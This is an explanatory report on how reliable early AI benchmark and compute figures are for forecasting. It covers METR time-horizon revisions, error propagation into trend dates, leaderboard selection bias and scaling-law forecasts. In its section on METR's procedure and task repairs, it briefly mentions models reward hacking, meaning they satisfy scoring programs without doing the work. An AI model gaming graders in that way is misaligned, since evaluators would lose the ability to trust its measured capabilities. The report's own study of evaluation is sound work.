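# How reliable early measurements of AI capability and compute are for forecasting

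## What is measured early, and what it is later compared with

Most quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence extend a trend in published measurements, such as test scores, the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can finish, or the amount of computation used to train them. These measurements can change after publication. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's new model Claude Opus 4.6 had a "50% time horizon" of about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported. This means roughly that the model should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. On March 3 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the estimate dropped to 11 hours and 59 minutes, the figure that METR (2026) gives in a later note on its modeling choices.

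The 14.5 hours was a provisional measurement, a published figure that may change as more data, better methods or corrections arrive. A revision is the difference between a later and an earlier published figure for the same thing, here about minus 2.5 hours, or 17 percent. (Economists call a revision news if it adds new information and noise if it removes an error in the first figure.) A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. METR's tables of time horizons on February 20 and March 3 are two vintages, and two forecasters who each downloaded a different one would have fitted their trends to different numbers. The final value is the figure used to judge a forecast, though for many AI measures it is only the latest version.

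### How each figure is made

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluator gives the model each task with instructions, and often adds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run code or use other tools and returns the results to it. The evaluator also limits how many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and how long it may run. A program, a person or another AI model then grades the output. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

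All of these are choices, and different choices can yield different scores from one model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets this out in an equation, which in simplified form is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score, θ the model's underlying ability, p the prompts and tools, r the computing budget during the test, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε random error. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa uses the equation only to keep track of what affects a score, and does not estimate it. A forecaster wants to know θ but sees only Y, which can change when any of the other terms does. For example, different AI graders may give different scores to the same answers.

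A test score of 60 percent means little to someone who has not seen the questions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed expressing test results in human working time, using a measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a statistical model predicts the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt) as the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable human time, as with many of its longest tasks, it uses an estimate.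 METR then tries the AI model on a small practice set, picks a suitable scaffold, and runs the model six independent times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and check that the token budget was large enough. Finally, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve passes through 50 percent. The whole procedure takes at least one to two weeks.

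A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of solving every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours on every run, failed another third on every run, and was inconsistent on the rest. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers wrote that many people overstate its precision.

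Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, so it measures an input rather than an ability. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the compute, because training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer describes its hardware instead, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time, and the fraction of top speed reached in practice. If the developer reveals neither, outsiders have to guess some of these inputs. The research group Epoch AI publishes many of the estimates that forecasters use.

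### Why a final value may never arrive

An early figure can be checked against a better one only if someone produces the better one, and often nobody can or nobody does. When METR released a new version of its measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had figures under the old version (METR, 2026). Developers had withdrawn some of the other 19 from public use, and METR passed over some because they had been far from the frontier when they were released. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that gives them tools. METR kept the old figures for all 19.

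Tests can also become saturated, meaning they have too few hard tasks left to tell strong models apart. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR called even its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon measured on the new tasks cannot simply be treated as a correction of one measured on the old tasks.

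Developers do not have to disclose how much compute they used for training. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems as of August 2026, 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves, had no compute estimate. These 19 included every closed system in the sample from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers release the trained model, had an estimate. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis and does not present it as a census, so the proportions may not hold for the industry. Still, the missing estimates are for the newest commercial models, which forecasters most want to know about, and Costa rightly warns against treating the gaps as random.

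### Why figures change

At least five different things can move a published figure, and a forecaster should not respond to them all in the same way.

Sampling error comes from the limited number of tasks and attempts. Other tasks of the same kind, or another run of the same ones, would have produced a somewhat different number. METR estimates the size of this error by resampling its data many times and recomputing the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR researcher Ajeya Cotra noted on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). A correction of 2.5 hours is small compared with that range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein warning that the noise in the estimate was extreme.

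In March, METR found that a penalty term in its curve fitting had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon of the strongest models and tended to lower that of the weakest. More data would not have removed this mistake. METR also found problems in the test tasks. In preparing Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 tasks and altered 53, generally because the description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors.

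METR also added 73 tasks in that release, which changed the measure itself. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The old figure was not necessarily wrong, since the two figures describe performance on different sets of tasks. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the changed task set and to random variation between runs, and thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Because the release combined repairs, additions and fresh runs, the two GPT-5 figures alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

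Better elicitation can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. METR switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the old tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, but on the new set of tasks, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon under both. The computing budget can matter much more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science when models may use more computing power before giving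 a final answer. A launch score obtained on a small computing budget may therefore understate what the same model can do a few months later with better tools and more tokens.

Late disclosure mostly affects compute. An outside estimate is not corrected until the developer publishes the actual figure, or enough about its chips and data for someone to calculate it. Further testing of the model would do little to make that correction happen sooner.

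Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model before the test, typically through its training data, and raise its score without raising its ability. The error may never lead to a revision, because running the test again gives the same inflated result, and a confidence interval computed from those results does not account for it. Finding it requires a separate check, such as testing the model on new questions of matching difficulty or searching the training data, which outsiders seldom see. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, which reduces the risk.

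Even a figure free of these errors may not measure what people want to predict. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are well specified, come mostly from software and related fields, and can be scored automatically. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. The November update included some work that requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

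Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Fithian (2026) provides some evidence for this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyzes results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and repeating the measurements would not make the two steps equal.

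### How a trend becomes a date

The simplest forecast assumes exponential growth, in which a quantity always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour in January 2024, 2 hours in July 2024 and 4 hours in January 2025. The doubling time is then six months. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 0, 1 and 2, which lie on a straight line when plotted against time. To predict when the horizon will reach 32 hours, whose logarithm is 5, a forecaster extends the line by three more six-month steps, to July 2026.

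If y is the horizon and t is the date, the line is log₂ y = a + bt. The doubling time is 1/b, and the horizon crosses a threshold Y at t = (log₂ Y − a)/b. Real measurements scatter around the line, so the forecaster usually picks the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

The straight line represents exponential growth, which is an assumption. METR tested it on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. It decided against an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of slowing. Small changes in the data can also greatly change the estimated ceiling of an S-shaped curve when only its early part has been observed.

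Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the leading model on METR's tasks had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. METR later called its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so its tasks could not have shown whether her forecast was right.

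Some forecasters plot capability against training compute instead of date. This requires both figures for each model, but only seven of Costa's 62 systems had a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

Revising a measurement can shift forecast dates, as the correction of Claude Opus 4.6's figure from 14.5 to 12 hours shows. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. If a forecaster extends the trend at that rate from this latest figure alone, the correction moves the forecast date for every later threshold back by about 36 days. A line fitted to many models would move less, unless the same mistake had affected their figures too.

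## How errors in early figures carry into a forecast

An error in an early figure may move a forecast date, change the slope of the trend behind it, or only make the forecast less certain. The result depends on how the error arose and which data points it affects. Much of the relevant statistics comes from economics and medicine, where researchers have long worked with figures they knew to be imperfect.

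### News and noise

Let P be a provisional measurement and F the final value, so that the revision is F − P. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, described two extremes. At one of them, the provisional figure equals the final value plus a measurement error e that has nothing to do with F:

P = F + e (noise)

The revision is then −e. It is uncorrelated with the final value but negatively correlated with the provisional one, because a high provisional figure probably contains a positive error, which the revision will remove.

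At the other extreme, the provisional figure is an efficient forecast, meaning that it already makes the best use of everything known at the time. Later data then add something new, n:

F = P + n (news)

Here the revision n is uncorrelated with the first figure, P. If high first figures tended to be revised down, whoever produced them could have lowered them in advance, so the figures would not have been efficient. The revision is correlated with the final figure, F, because F includes n.

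A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the final scores of a group of models on some test average 50, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the first scores also contain noise with a standard deviation of 6 points. The variance is the standard deviation squared, and the variances of unrelated quantities add, so the first scores have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100. A new model gets a first score of 70. The best guess at its final score is 50 + (64/100) × 20 = 62.8, and a forecaster should expect a downward revision of about 7 points before anyone repeats the test. In general, with μ for the group's average:

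best guess of F = μ + λ(P − μ), where λ = σ²(F) / (σ²(F) + σ²(e))

Statisticians call this shrinkage, since λ is less than 1 and pulls the figure toward the average.

Now suppose that the first scores are efficient forecasts with a standard deviation of 8, and that news with a standard deviation of 6 arrives later. The best guess for a model with a first score of 70 is then 70, because shrinking it would discard information that the evaluator had already weighed correctly. Noise revisions reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 10 to 8, while news revisions raise it from 8 to 10.

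The kind of revision to expect depends on how the producer makes the first figure. Mankiw and Shapiro, studying US gross national product, expected noise if the statistical agency simply pieced its source data together, and news if it filled the gaps with good statistical methods or expert judgment. By that standard, the random error in a raw benchmark score is noise, because the evaluator doesn't adjust the score for what similar models achieved. An outside estimate of training compute could be closer to news if the estimator has combined all the evidence on chips, running time and cost into a best guess.

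Many figures combine an adjustment with new error. *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) discusses an agency that adjusts its raw data toward what past values imply, but adds random error in the process. Users should take such a figure at face value only if the adjustment is right and the added error is zero. Errors can also persist from one release to the next, as they would if an evaluator used the same faulty grading program for several models in a row. If the last figure was too high for a reason that still applies, a forecaster should subtract part of that error from the new figure.

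Forecasters usually fit their model to the latest vintage of the data, in which the old figures have been revised many times and the newest not at all. Clements and Galvão quote the economists Kishor and Koenig, who compared this to building a cider press and then feeding oranges into it. Mixing the figures this way also distorts the forecaster's stated uncertainty about the next first figure. When revisions are noise, the old figures have lost much of their error and scatter less than new first figures, so the forecaster's interval comes out too narrow. When revisions are news, the interval comes out too wide. One remedy is to fit the model only to figures at the same stage, such as first estimates. An AI dataset has the same problem if evaluators have retested the older models and corrected their scores but have only a launch score for the newest.

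### Errors in a fitted trend

The trend line from the previous section is log₂ y = a + bt, where y is the time horizon and t is the date. An error that multiplies y therefore adds to log₂ y. According to METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, which is plus or minus one doubling on this scale.

Suppose five models came out half a year apart, at t = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 years. Random errors in their horizons, with an average of zero, push the fitted slope up as often as down, so they do not bias it. They do make it less certain. If s is the scatter of the true horizons around the line and e the measurement error, both as standard deviations in doublings, then:

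standard error of the slope = √((s² + e²) / S), where S = Σ(t − t̄)²

The bar denotes an average, and for these five dates S is 2.5. With a scatter of 0.3 doublings and perfect measurement, the standard error of the slope is 0.19 doublings per year. Adding a measurement error of 0.5 doublings raises it to 0.37. This nearly doubles the width of the interval for the slope but doesn't change its expected center.

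Random error in the explanatory variable does more damage. On a plot of capability against training compute, errors in the compute figures spread the points out sideways without any matching vertical spread, so the fitted line is too flat. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, give the standard result for a straight line with one explanatory variable. Instead of the true slope, the analyst estimates the true slope times an attenuation factor:

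λ = σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + σ²(u))

σ²(x) is the variance of the true explanatory variable and σ²(u) the variance of the error in it. This is the same ratio as in shrinkage. With variances of 1 and 0.25, λ is 0.8. Sherlock and colleagues simulated 50 data points with those variances and a true slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.06 when they used the true values and 0.84 when they used the values with error. In 1,000 repetitions the slope consistently came out too low, and the confidence interval did not widen much, so an analyst could be quite sure of the wrong answer. Collecting more points with the same kind of error would only make the estimate settle more firmly on 0.8.

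Developers announce release dates, so a trend plotted against time avoids this problem. A trend plotted against estimated compute may not, unless the true values are scattered around the estimates, with errors that can't be predicted from the estimates themselves. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and Sherlock and colleagues confirm that it leaves the slope of a straight line unbiased. For fitting such a line, a guess at a model's compute that makes full use of the available information is therefore better than a noisy measurement with an error of the same size.

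Adding a second explanatory variable can make attenuation much worse. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes a simulation of how blood pressure relates to creatinine, a substance in the blood, after adjusting for age. The simulated blood pressure readings were up to 98 percent reliable, meaning that 98 percent of their variance was real, but the estimated relationship was 62.5 percent too weak. Much of the real variation followed age, so most of the variation left after adjusting for age was error.

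Compute and release date pose a similar problem, since newer models have generally used more compute. Suppose the logarithm of compute has a variance of 4, release dates account for 3.5 of it, and the estimates contain error with a variance of 0.5. If the regression includes only compute, λ is 4/4.5, or 0.89. If it also includes release date, λ falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5, and the coefficient for date includes some of the effect of compute. When several variables contain errors, the direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Random measurement error* gives medical examples in which a relationship appeared weaker, stronger or unchanged.

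If every figure is too high by the same factor f, every point on the logarithmic plot moves up by log₂ f, which changes the intercept a but not the slope b. METR's choices about human working times can have roughly this effect. According to the January note, averaging those times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would give task lengths about 25 percent longer. If METR had used the ordinary mean, and the difference had been the same for short and long tasks, every horizon would have been about 25 percent higher and the doubling time would have been the same.

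An error that grows over time changes the slope of a trend. METR reported that its March 2026 correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. Suppose an error of this kind had overstated horizons by an amount that rose evenly from zero to 25 percent over two years (a 20 percent cut would reverse a 25 percent overstatement). It would have added 0.32 doublings to the measured growth, or 0.16 per year. A true doubling time of 131 days, or 2.79 doublings per year, would have looked like 124 days.

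METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could also contain an error that grows with task length. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. The January note argues that even errors related to task length would hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. This seems right, since an error that grew steadily to a factor of 2 over that range would change the slope by only about 8 percent.

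The recent trend is more sensitive to errors in the estimated length of long tasks. If models seem to have gone from 1-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks, but METR's estimates for the long tasks are twice the true length, the real rise was to 4-hour tasks, or two doublings instead of three. According to the note, METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a version of this concern, that errors on long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

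Some points also affect the line more than others. The table shows what happens in the five-model example if one horizon is too high by a factor of 2.

| Release date of the model with the error | Change in slope (doublings per year) | Change in the forecast for year 4 (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Year 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Year 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Year 1.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Year 2 | +0.4 | +1.4 |

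The change in slope is (t − t̄)/S, and the change in the forecast for a later date t* is 1/5 + (t − t̄)(t* − t̄)/S. Points at the ends have high leverage, meaning they pull the line strongly toward themselves. The oldest and newest models have equal leverage on the fitted line, but the newest matters more for a forecast. An overstated old figure raises the line's average height and lowers its slope, and these effects partly cancel at later dates. An overstated new figure raises both, so a one-doubling error becomes a 1.4-doubling error in the forecast for two years later.

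The newest figures also tend to be the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 4.4 times the estimate under the old task set and still 2.3 times under Time Horizon 1.1. A forecaster can use weighted least squares, which weights each point in inverse proportion to its variance. If the newest point in the example has twice the standard error of the others, this reduces its effect on the forecast for year 4 from 1.4 doublings to about 0.6. But the line also responds more slowly if progress has sped up.

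### From an error to a date

Suppose the current horizon is H, the doubling time is d, and the forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach Y. The waiting time is d × log₂(Y/H). If H is too high by a factor f, the true distance is log₂ f doublings longer, and the forecast date is too early by:

date shift = d × log₂ f

At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2 moves the forecast date by 131 days, and a factor of 1.25 moves it by 42 days. The shift is the same whether the threshold is one doubling away or ten, and it is smaller when the trend is steeper. When METR introduced its measure in 2025, Bloom and colleagues pointed out that even an error of a factor of 10 would change arrival dates by only about two years. METR had found a doubling time of seven months, and a factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at that rate.

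An error in the doubling time builds up with distance. If N is the number of doublings still to go, then:

date shift = N × (change in d)

Time Horizon 1.1 cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This moves a forecast date 34 days earlier for each doubling needed to reach the threshold. The shift is 68 days for a threshold two doublings away and 340 days for one ten doublings away, which is a horizon about 1,000 times longer than the current one. A factor-of-2 error in the current horizon moves the date by one doubling time, or 131 days, so the change in doubling time matters more once the threshold is about four doublings away.

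The doubling time changed because METR revised its estimates at the two ends of the trend in opposite directions. It lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. If it had raised every estimate by 55 percent, all forecast dates would have moved earlier by 0.63 doubling times, or 83 days at the new rate, no matter how far ahead they were.

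The 131-day doubling time is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 1,070 to 1,610 days for ten doublings. The estimate also depends on the starting date of the fit. Fitting only models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days under Time Horizon 1.1, which brings the tenth doubling forward by another 420 days, a larger change than the whole revision made.

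If the errors in the current level and the doubling time are unrelated, a forecaster can combine them roughly as follows:

standard error of the date = √((d × e)² + (N × g)²)

Here e is the standard error of the current level in doublings, and g is the standard error of the doubling time in days. METR's interval implies that g is about 14 days. If e is half a doubling, the standard error of the date is about 71 days for a threshold two doublings away, almost all of it from error in the current level. For a threshold ten doublings away, it is about 155 days, mostly from error in the doubling time. Retesting the newest model more carefully would therefore improve a short-range forecast a lot and a long-range one much less, unless the new result also changed the estimated doubling time.

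### Weighing a new figure against the trend

When a surprising figure comes out, a forecaster has two estimates of the model's ability, the measurement and the value that the earlier trend implied. If their errors are independent and neither is biased, the most precise combination weights each by the inverse of its variance. With measurement y and its standard error e, and trend prediction m and its standard error k:

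weight on the measurement = (1/e²) / (1/e² + 1/k²) = k² / (k² + e²)

The trend prediction gets the rest of the weight. Clements and Galvão give the same formula for a noisy first estimate of economic growth. This is shrinkage again, but toward the trend instead of the group average.

Suppose the trend implies a horizon of 8 hours, with a standard error of half a doubling, and the first measurement is 16 hours.

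| Standard error of the measurement (doublings) | Weight on the measurement | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 13.9 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 11.3 hours |
| 1 | 0.20 | 9.2 hours |
| 2 | 0.06 | 8.3 hours |

As the noise grows, the weight on the measurement approaches zero and the estimate approaches the trend. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, close to the third row. A forecaster who trusted the earlier trend to within half a doubling should have moved their estimate only about a fifth of the way toward the new figure.

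That conclusion depends on k, which has to account for the chance that the trend has changed. A forecaster who thinks a sudden jump is plausible should use a larger k, which gives the measurement more weight. The prediction must use only earlier data, because a trend line fitted to the new figure as well would count that figure twice. If the producer has already blended the figure with a prediction, so that later revisions reflect only new information, the forecaster should use the figure without adjusting it.

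### Unknown, shared and selected errors

The formulas require a known error size, and a forecaster who gets it wrong can do worse than one who ignores the measurement. Suppose the measurement in the last example has a true standard error of 1 doubling, but the forecaster believes it is 0.5 and so gives the measurement half the weight. The forecaster then believes the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.35 doublings, when it is actually 0.56, which is worse than the 0.5 from the trend alone. METR's published intervals cover the sampling of tasks and runs, but they don't widen to reflect the error added by a mistake in the statistical model or in the human times. When nobody knows the size of an error, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several plausible values and check whether the conclusion holds.

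They also assume that the quantity being measured stays the same. Time Horizon 1.1 changed the tasks and probably changed that quantity slightly, so part of the drop from 165 to 131 days may reflect that change rather than a corrected error. A forecaster then has to decide which set of tasks the forecast is about.

AI data violate the assumption of independence most plainly. The statistical model behind METR's original curve fitting assumes that all runs are independent given the length of the task, which Fithian calls "certainly wrong". To account for this, METR sorts its 228 tasks into 79 families of related tasks and gives large families less weight in the fit. Repeated runs of one task are even more strongly correlated. If the results of n runs have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they contain as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, so six runs with a correlation of 0.8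 contain as much as 1.2 independent runs.

Correlated errors also limit how much can be learned by combining whole measurements. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors give less information than three independent ones, and adding more estimates with the same correlation could never give more information than about 3.3 independent ones. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa does not count these results as 52 replications because they share tasks, procedures and curve-fitting choices. Agreement between METR's two versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one.

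Shared errors do less harm to comparisons between models. If a set of tasks happens to suit AI models unusually well, it may raise all their horizons by a similar factor, which moves the level and leaves the slope alone. But they can spoil the weighting of a new figure against the trend. When the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the measurement becomes:

(k² − ρke) / (k² + e² − 2ρke)

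If the trend has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, the new measurement has a standard error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the new measurement is exactly zero. The measurement contains the same error as the trend, so it can't correct the trend.

Selection can also turn random error into bias. An evaluator who tries several prompts or settings and reports the best result will tend to report a lucky one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared such results with reference values for 11 open-weight models and found the results consistently too high. A confidence interval around the best result does not correct this, because it is centered on the same inflated value.

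Picking the top score on a leaderboard is the same kind of selection. If ten models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above their true success rate. On a test of 500 tasks with a true success rate of 78 percent, one standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the top score would on average be almost 3 points too high. The excess is smaller when the models are tested on the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's score. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 1.3 points.

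Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much real leaderboards overstate the top score. One of them was SWE-bench Verified, with scores for 173 systems on 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, re-ranked the systems, and recorded how far each new leader's score exceeded its own score on the full set. They then rescaled the average excess to 500 tasks. They estimated that the 79.2 percent score of the two systems tied for first place was overstated by 0.9 points.

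That is a small correction to a score, but it is large compared with the gains that set new records. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not statistically separate the top 13 systems. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. On two tests with only 50 tasks each, Xu and colleagues estimated that scores were overstated by 3.1 and 3.9 points. Keeping the questions secret does not remove this bias, because it comes from chance, not leaked answers.

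Selection matters for trends because forecasters often fit them to record-holders only. METR originally tested 28 models and fitted its trend to the 15 it labeled state of the art, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). Leaving out weaker models makes sense for forecasting the frontier, but when measured results decide which models count as the frontier, models with lucky results are more likely to be included. Their scores therefore tend to overestimate their ability. If the overestimate is constant over time, only the trend's level is wrong. If the number of close competitors grows, so does the overestimate, and the trend looks too steep. Going from two equally good models to ten raises the expected overestimate for the top scorer from 0.56 to 1.54 standard errors. If the errors are independent and the standard error is half a doubling, this adds about half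 a doubling of apparent progress, or 64 days at METR's rate, even if no model has improved.

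## Experiments that predict a finished model from small or partial training runs

Before an expensive training run, AI developers usually train smaller models in a similar way and extrapolate the results. When the large run ends, they can compare the forecast with the outcome. Few other AI forecasts can be tested as cleanly, because the developer knows how much compute it used and measures every model in the same way.

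### Scaling laws

These forecasts usually start with a model's loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens was about 14 percent.

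A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. When only the number of parameters N limits the model, the loss is L = (k/N)^0.076, where k is a constant, and plotting L against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

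That formula has no floor, but text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with a perfect model, and the other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. To fit the formula, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D, record the final losses, and use a program to search for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones. They then insert the N and D of the planned run to predict its final loss.

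*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later estimated these constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats. The first term, which is irreducible, makes up about 92 percent of the total. Small percentage errors in forecasts of loss are therefore less impressive than they sound, because a forecast that misses the total by 1 percent misses the part that training can reduce by about 13 percent.

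### Forecasts registered in advance

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast, made shortly after GPT-4's training began and without any results from the run, was accurate.

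OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, from models with at most one thousandth of its compute. The quantity that followed a power law was the average negative logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

This method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of a zero success rate is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

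The GPT-4 Technical Report charts the loss and HumanEval results without stating the prediction errors as numbers, and it plots compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's undisclosed total, so outsiders can't repeat the fits. It also describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

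The open research project Marin has since run a more transparent test with Delphi, a set of models trained by one recipe at many sizes. Marin registered a forecast for its largest run, which used 10²³ FLOP, and the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. The forecast relied on runs that used at most 1/300 of that compute. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on seven Delphi runs between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. The Delphi team's forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average, while a standard Hoffmann-type formula fitted to 81 small Delphi runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. The choice of formula greatly affected accuracy even though the runs shared one recipe and their compute was known exactly.

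### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Developers also use scaling laws to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, estimated the exponent at about 0.5. With 1,000 times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first law and about 32 times larger under the second, with the rest of the compute going to more data.

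Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. Developers who had followed the 2020 law had been building models that were too large and training them on too little data.

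Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the use of partly trained models. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss. In a run planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high at 20 billion, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from that point has a higher loss than a model whose whole run was planned for 20 billion. Treating such checkpoints as finished models makes training on less data look worse than it is.

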